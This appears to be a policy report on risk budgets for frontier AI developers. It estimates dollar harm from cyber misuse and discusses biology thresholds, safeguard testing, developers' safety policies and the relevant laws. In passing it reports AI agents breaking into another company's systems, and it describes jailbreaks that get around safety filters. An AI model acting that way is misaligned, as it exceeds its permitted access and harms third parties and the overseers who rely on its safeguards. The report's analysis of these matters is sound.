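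To estimate the formula's values in dollars, Anterola and colleagues divide the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime among ten types of attack. They then assume a number of attempts that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each type. For ransomware against large companies, they start with 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of those added attempts succeed and each success causes $4 million in harm, the added harm is $12 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

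Across all ten types, the model adds $67.9 billion a year on a public API.

| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Safeguards would have to cut exposure by about 98.5% from what a public API allows to bring the figures below that threshold. The laws apply the $1 billion to a single incident rather than a year's total, so Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference.

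The result for vetted access depends on release factors that Anterola and colleagues chose without measurements. They assume that vetting leaves only 0.1% of the exposure for amateurs, who rarely pass identity checks, but 9% for the most capable states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The result for a public API is more robust. With cybercrime costs at $500 billion, their estimates of AI's contribution would have to be almost 70 times too high for the added harm to fall below $1 billion.

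The calibration is less useful for setting a capability limit. A model that never completes The Last Ones still adds $49.9 billion in harm, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fake business emails and other common attacks, which the calculation does not link to the range. Going from no completions to six in ten raises the total by only 36%. A developer using these figures could hardly stay within its share by limiting the model's performance on the range, so it would have to restrict access.

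The calibration could overstate or understate the harm. It leaves out defenders' use of AI, which would lower the total to $30.7 billion if it cancelled 75% of the harm from the more common attacks. It also counts only extra attempts, not any help AI gives attackers who would have struck anyway. If AI raised those attackers' success rate in ransomware against large companies from the assumed 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion.

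The chance of success is also uncertain. Multiplying SaferAI's probabilities for each step of a ransomware attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the range. Anterola and colleagues use the range result in their totals and do not resolve the discrepancy.

They therefore propose a trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, is distinguishable from zero. Their statistical test adds little, since a single success is enough to pass it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both reached this threshold in April 2026, so only harder tests can distinguish the models that followed.

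Developers already release the same model under different conditions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is available to the public with strict filters, while Mythos is limited to vetted users and has looser filters. When Fable's filters flag a cyber request, an older model usually answers instead. Under a risk budget, one cyber share would have to cover the risk from both versions and the risk that someone steals their shared weights.

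### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same approach to biological weapons but do not estimate harm. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

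The available tests also concentrate on the wrong stages. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Models already score near the top on planning tests, but few tests cover the physical work and practical skill needed to obtain, prepare and release a pathogen. If the chance of success at one necessary stage stays close to zero, better planning makes little difference. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening these practical barriers.

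Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to testing the whole process. Claude Opus 4 improved the scores of participants' protocols by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These differences may be due to chance, because the samples were small and the results had no error ranges.

Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that could work once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The model would cross the threshold if at least a tenth of the simulated results showed, for example, a doubled chance of success, mainly because of help with the physical stages. Until that evidence exists, a developer with a $10 million biology share cannot derive the required safeguards from a test score.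 It can plan with a pessimistic forecast of the final outcome or impose fixed requirements.

### Planning with an upper estimate

The $300 million of cyber harm in the example is a mean, and the true figure could be much higher. The simulations by Murray and colleagues produce a distribution of harm, so the developer can plan for a higher figure. If it is 90% confident that the harm is below $900 million, it can use that amount, and the safeguards then have to remove 90% of the harm instead of 70%.

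The upper estimate has to be high enough to be cautious. In SaferAI's ransomware study, an upper estimate set at the 75th percentile would have been lower than the mean.

Test results can also understate what a model can do. Campos and colleagues want testers to try as hard as attackers would to bring out a model's abilities, including by using extra computing power. On The Last Ones, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

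Cautious safeguards can be stricter than necessary. If the mean estimate was right, safeguards that remove 90% of the harm leave $30 million, so two thirds of the share goes unused while customers lose legitimate uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber skills, and accepts that the filters block some harmless work. They trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, but less often than the ones Fable 5 had at launch, so better filters can reduce how much harmless work is blocked.

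Adding the upper estimates for all scenarios gives a total that is more cautious than any one of them, unless the same errors affect all the scenarios. A developer could instead simulate the total risk and check that it stays within the budget with 90% confidence.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026. Early tests could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so the company responded to that possibility.

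### Tracking the risk after release

Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor the indicators after release and to watch for new tools and techniques that make a finished model more capable. They also recommend a risk register that records, for each risk, who is responsible, how large it is before and after safeguards, and what the developer plans to do about it. With a risk budget, the register would also record the size of each share and how much of it the latest estimate uses.

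Developers can use real incidents to correct the estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month, demanding up to $500,000. Later in 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A developer can count only the cases it detects, and it has to judge what the attackers would have achieved without its model.

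If each successful attack costs $2 million, a $90 million share allows an average of 45 a year, or about 11 per quarter. If the risk were exactly at that limit, the chance of 20 or more successes in a quarter would be only about 1%, so 20 cases would be strong evidence that the model had exceeded its share. A quarter with few detected attacks would be weaker evidence of safety, since the developer may have missed some.

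Counting incidents doesn't work for rare disasters. A model with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, twice the limit in the earlier example, will almost certainly not cause one in a given year. The developer has to rely on its indicators instead. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine incidents, test results and expert judgement into a risk estimate, and to update it when any of them changes.

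Updates should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. Murray and colleagues suggest reviewing a risk model when it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but no increase appears in real-world figures.

### When a scenario exceeds its share

Suppose new incidents raise the estimate of cyber harm before safeguards from $300 million to $450 million. Safeguards that remove 70% of the harm would then leave $135 million, $45 million over the share. They would have to remove 80% to meet the $90 million share.

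Restricting a released model's use is the equivalent of pausing development. The developer could tighten the filters at once, limit advanced features to vetted customers, and withdraw the model if that is not enough. Before release, when it has less revenue to lose, it should set a deadline for each step. It can't apply any of these steps to copies of the weights that people have downloaded, so an open release needs a larger safety margin from the start.

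A developer that exceeds its share for cyber misuse may prefer to borrow from another scenario. Suppose manipulation has a share of $10 million and seems to use only $4 million. Moving the spare $6 million would still leave cyber misuse $39 million over its limit.

Even a transfer large enough to cover the overrun has problems. If the developer can redraw the shares whenever one runs out, only the total still limits the risk. The spare amount may not exist, because manipulation is hard to detect and its risk may therefore be underestimated. A transfer can also move risk from one group of people to another without their consent.

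Campos and colleagues give no rules for transfers. A developer could adopt some before training, when it does not yet know which product will need the extra room:

- Somebody outside the product teams has to approve each transfer.
- The developer calculates the spare amount from an upper estimate. If manipulation might use $9 million, only $1 million is available.
- No transfer can raise a fixed cap, such as one on biological weapons.
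- The developer has to correct an existing overrun before it can transfer anything, so that it cannot use a transfer to excuse the overrun afterwards.
- It publishes the amount and the reasons.

These rules would make the budget less efficient, because some of the allowed risk would go unused even where using it could bring real benefits. An emergency exception would be hard to justify, since a developer facing an overrun can restrict the model instead.

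### How well safeguards can be measured

A developer who claims that safeguards remove 70% of the harm needs evidence about harm, but most available tests measure other things, such as how often a model refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it does not mean that the safeguards prevent 91.5% of the harm. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But the developer may close the account before the tenth attempt, and a single answer is rarely enough for a whole attack.

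AISI measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The extra hours can't be converted into a percentage of harm prevented, because once a jailbreak is published, others can copy it in seconds.

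Tests of safeguards can saturate too. Fable 5.1's filters got the top score on Anthropic's own test of whether they catch harmful cyber requests. Anthropic considers the filters extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around. A perfect score on known examples does not show whether the filters would miss 1% or 10% of new attacks.

The number of tests needed is manageable. If nine randomly chosen attacks in a row fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 30% of such attacks would succeed. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1.5% would succeed takes about 200 failures in a row. The harder problem is choosing attacks that represent what will be tried by criminals, who will look for whatever the testers missed.

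Anterola and colleagues list the data an auditor would need, including how often identity checks accept impostors, how often monitoring misses misuse and how easily criminals can take over legitimate accounts. They found that these data are scattered and that some may not be public. They therefore treat the 98.5% cut as a target for audits and do not claim that existing safeguards achieve it.

Restrictions on access are probably easier to check than filters. An auditor can count the approved customers and send in fake applicants to see how many pass. A developer could count only the reduction in harm that outside testers have confirmed. If they confirm a 50% reduction, the $90 million share allows a model that would cause $180 million of harm without safeguards, and the developer has to delay the planned model, which would cause $300 million.

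## What AI developers and regulators do now

No leading AI developer has published a limit on the total risk its models may create, so none has published how it would divide that total among threats. American and European rules do not set a total limit either. Developers' safety policies set separate limits for different threats, mostly based on what a model can do. In practice, developers are stricter about some threats than others, and in 2026 they had to decide how to release models that were exceptionally good at both coding and hacking.

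### What the safety policies limit

Three of the main developers each rely on one policy: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in May 2026 added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) is one of twelve such policies that the research organisation METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

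| Developer | Threats with thresholds | What the thresholds measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | What the model can do, and how much people rely on it |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement and other loss of control | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and similar weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | For weapons and cyberattack, the harm that the model's help would add |
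| Meta | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | How much the model would contribute to a specific catastrophe |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | How often the finished model answers dangerous requests or lies |

Campos and colleagues want a limit that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI publishes a severity threshold but not the probability it would accept. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer document sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI writes there that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

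Google DeepMind comes closest to using expected harm, the quantity that a risk budget divides. A model reaches the company's cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company gives no figure for "severe", so two of its assessors could agree on a model's expected harm and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

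Meta is more specific about its tests. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high" until it takes harder tests. Meta confirms that rating if, for example, the model takes over a realistic company network without setting off an alarm in at least one of ten attempts.

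As an example of a minimum level for biology safeguards, Meta says a model has to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers disguise the requests with typical tricks. xAI sets similar limits. Its models may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and may lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK.

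In SaferAI's terms, Meta's hacking score is a key risk indicator and its refusal rate is a key control indicator. But neither company explains how much harm its numbers correspond to. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of disguised requests about biological weapons and still meet the threshold in Meta's example, and nobody outside the company can tell how likely an epidemic would then be.

Meta also combines its assessments of different threat scenarios into one risk level. A single dangerous scenario is enough to make the whole model "high" risk, so the combined level works like a maximum rather than a sum. A model just below the limit in ten scenarios gets the same rating as a model just below it in one. Meta also doesn't let low biological risk offset higher cyber risk, which a risk budget could allow.

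### Which threats have stricter limits

The limits differ between threats. Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for models that reach its cyber and weapons thresholds, but only for weapons does it have a second, lower threshold, which covers attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. It says stricter security in the cyber case would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model. Defences against certain weapons of mass destruction are much harder to build.

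OpenAI has three risk tiers for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework* had thresholds for persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to their removal, arguing that society could not cope with the most extreme level of persuasion OpenAI had described. The policy sets no limit on a threat that lacks a threshold, whereas a risk budget would have to assign that threat a share, even if the share was only a guess.

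The latest version found of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no cyber threshold, although coding is one of the main strengths of Anthropic's models. Earlier versions had no formal cyber threshold either, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. The policy has not included that entry since Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

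The policy covers only "catastrophic" risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. TheZvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds their omission odd. Anthropic does restrict its models' hacking abilities through product safeguards, and it addresses legal definitions of catastrophe in separate documents. However, its main policy does not state how much cyber risk is acceptable.

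### Where benefits enter the decision

Campos and colleagues want a model's expected benefits and intended focus to guide the division of risk before training. Meta already records each frontier model's anticipated capabilities, intended uses and expected benefits. It uses them to find comparable models and plan its tests, but not to set a different risk limit for each threat.

Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. This could favour a model with valuable uses, but the company decides case by case and sets no total amount of acceptable risk for the model.

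Anthropic weighs benefits against risk more broadly, in a risk report it publishes every three to six months. The report assesses each threat, gives an overall assessment of risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Of the five developers, Anthropic comes closest to considering total risk. But it assesses the risk after building the models and sets no maximum in advance. It also expresses key conclusions in words rather than numbers. In August 2026, for example, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

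Before 2026, Anthropic's policy was closer to a fixed limit in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now says that under its old policy it promised to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry-wide standard.

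### SaferAI's assessment of twelve policies

Before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta adopted their current policies, SaferAI measured how far developers' policies were from its own recommendations. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria for how they identify, evaluate, reduce and govern risk. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

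Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
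| Governing risk management | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A developer would need to look for these risks to decide how large a reserve to hold.

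SaferAI's assessment scores companies on criteria taken from its own framework, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both, so SaferAI is not a neutral judge. A low score shows that a company has not adopted SaferAI's approach, but it is weaker evidence that the company is unsafe. Readers who disagree with a score can check it because SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind it.

The peer ceiling is also evidence that better policies are feasible, since each practice behind it is already followed by at least one company. But no company has come close to meeting SaferAI's standard for a risk tolerance, which a risk budget depends on, so this evidence is missing for that part of the framework.

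Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and they warn that actual practice may differ. A company could have a private numerical tolerance and even divide it among threats. Outsiders would then have to infer the division from how the company releases its models.

### How developers released strong coding models in 2026

Anthropic mostly controlled cyber risk by deciding who could use a model's skills. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released a later model to the public with filters, as Fable 5, and to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5. It also used the next version, Mythos 5.1, to power a security product for all Claude Enterprise customers, who could benefit from the model's skills without direct access to it.

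In October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its existing verification scheme to create three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes them:

- **Defense Access** is for security teams, maintainers of free software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. It covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects many companies to qualify and aims to answer applications within days.
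- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individual researchers can't apply, and Anthropic still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions. It is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

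Anthropic tested the effect on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times at each level of access tested.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model had the same underlying skill throughout, but its success rate varied from zero to 68% depending on its intended users. This approach lets a developer keep most of a strong coding model's value without giving everyone its hacking ability. The remaining risk depends on how often criminals pass the checks or take over an approved account, which the test did not measure.

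Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning free software up to October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were critical or high in severity. A developer could cite these numbers as benefits when arguing for allocating a large share of acceptable risk to cyber threats, but there is no comparable count of the attacks the models made possible.

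OpenAI slowed down its Astra model before releasing it. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had made significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that stronger monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of Astra's possible "Critical" cyber rating and the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI released Astra in September with cyber safeguards. These decisions show that OpenAI would not accept unlimited cyber risk to release a better coding model quickly, but also did not treat reaching its highest cyber level as an absolute barrier to release.

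Developers can also hold back a whole model or one of its skills. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had no current plans to release an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic also said in April that it had experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills while training Claude Opus 4.7. That experiment comes closest to what a developer would have to do if cyber threats were given only a small share of a model's acceptable risk, although Anthropic still wanted this general-purpose model to be good at coding.

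### Biology and the case for implicit shares

Anthropic treats biological risk similarly in some ways, blocking dangerous requests from the public and making exceptions for trusted users. The main difference is that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets formal thresholds for biological weapons. Once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections, which include filters, tests by outside hackers, and security against theft.

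Anthropic has also put particular effort into testing its biological safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met that goal in October with an automated system.

These choices could reflect an implicit division of risk, with a larger share for cyber misuse and a very small one for biological weapons. A company that sells coding tools has a commercial reason to divide risk this way. But the division would also make sense without that motive, because defenders can use hacking skills to repair software, while society can't repair its vulnerability to a new disease nearly as fast. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for treating the two threats differently. It isn't possible to tell from the releases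 alone whether commercial strategy or the nature of the threats explains these choices.

A developer's safeguards also don't show how large a share of the acceptable risk each threat scenario gets. Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of cyber harm and $20 million of biological harm a year without safeguards, and the developer's safeguards prevent 95% of the cyber harm and 50% of the biological harm. That leaves $50 million of cyber harm and $10 million of biological harm, so cyber misuse has five times as large a share. An outsider who saw only the safeguards might conclude that the developer was less tolerant of cyber risk.

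Published safeguards may not be the ones in operation. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on about 133 million of its conversations with contractors. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, so the added risk may have been small. But anyone using only Anthropic's policy to estimate how much of its acceptable risk it assigns to biological threats would have missed this gap.

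A developer would need a document written before training to show that it had divided its risk according to strategy. The document would state the model's expected capabilities, how much risk was allowed for each threat and why those amounts differed. Meta's early planning records contain the expected capabilities, but none of the five policies requires a developer to record the risk allowed for each threat or the reasons for the differences.

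### When a competitor's model changes the limit

Several policies allow a developer to consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection its own model needs. The argument is that a second model's marginal risk is low if criminals can already use an equally capable one with weak safeguards, so strict safeguards on the second model would prevent little harm and mainly inconvenience honest users.

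OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition gives little protection if the competitor has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could then greatly weaken its own and still meet the condition.

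Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, among other factors, when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it says that if a similarly capable model has few safeguards, Google's own release would probably add little risk. It can also recommend less security against theft if comparable models are poorly protected.

Meta uses a different reference point. In its cyber scenarios, it assesses whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without frontier AI, so a competitor's release does not automatically lower the estimate. But one route to Meta's "critical" rating requires that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which it could hardly do if a competitor's model already enabled the same one.

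Anthropic worries that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore allows itself to go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. When it uses this justification, it must describe the competition and its own efforts to get the risk regulated. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report, whereas normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

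Some of Anthropic's clauses have the opposite effect. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic acknowledges it may not have.

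Competitor clauses would undermine a risk budget that counted only marginal risk. Suppose a coding model uses its whole cyber share of $90 million, and then a competitor releases an equally good model without filters and most criminals switch to it. If the first model's marginal harm falls to $5 million, $85 million of its share seems to be free. The developer could loosen its filters or transfer that $85 million to manipulation, even though total harm to the public has risen. The competitor could later cite the loosened filters to justify its own lack of safeguards.

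The clauses address a real problem, because a safeguard that attackers can easily avoid may not be worth the burden it imposes. That is a reason to drop the safeguard, but it doesn't entitle the developer to use the apparent saving to take on more risk of another kind.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Total limit on risk | Division according to strategy |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No figure, but the overall risk must be acceptable | Not mentioned; each risk must also be acceptable separately |
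| California's SB 53 | None | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Not mentioned |
| US internal-control standards | Unknown until the standards appear | Unknown until the standards appear |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the existing framework most relevant to a risk budget. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each major threat based on what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Signatories must then justify accepting each risk and the overall risk, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that might fail.

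Developers have a reason to add up their risk estimates because they are required to judge the overall risk, but none of the five policies does this numerically. A developer could probably use a risk budget to meet this requirement. It would still have to justify the cyber risk separately, so a small biological share would not be enough to make a large cyber share acceptable. Measure 4.1 does not list a company's commercial strategy among the things that can make a risk acceptable.

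OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has three cyber tiers. The third closely matches the "Critical" level that GPT-6 Astra reached a few months later. If Astra is in the third tier, OpenAI needs a fourth, because the Code requires that one tier remain above the model.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law lets them set the acceptable level of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises, because it would be easier to show that a company had exceeded a published cyber share of $90 million than that it had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

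The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and involves the model in certain ways. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step might not. Damage from separate attacks isn't added together. If a model helped criminals carry out 5,000 ransomware attacks costing $800,000 each, none of them would count, even though the total damage would be $4 billion. A risk budget based on expected harm would include all of that damage.

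New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and uses nearly the same definition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have set a non-numerical limit on risk by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature removed that limit in later amendments. The law now relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's does.

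The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments and has not yet published its standards for developers' internal controls. Internal controls usually cover who may approve a decision, what records the company keeps and who checks them. Even if the standards let each company set the size of its risk budget, they could make the budget easier to enforce, for example by requiring someone outside the product team to approve any transfer from one threat scenario's share to another's.
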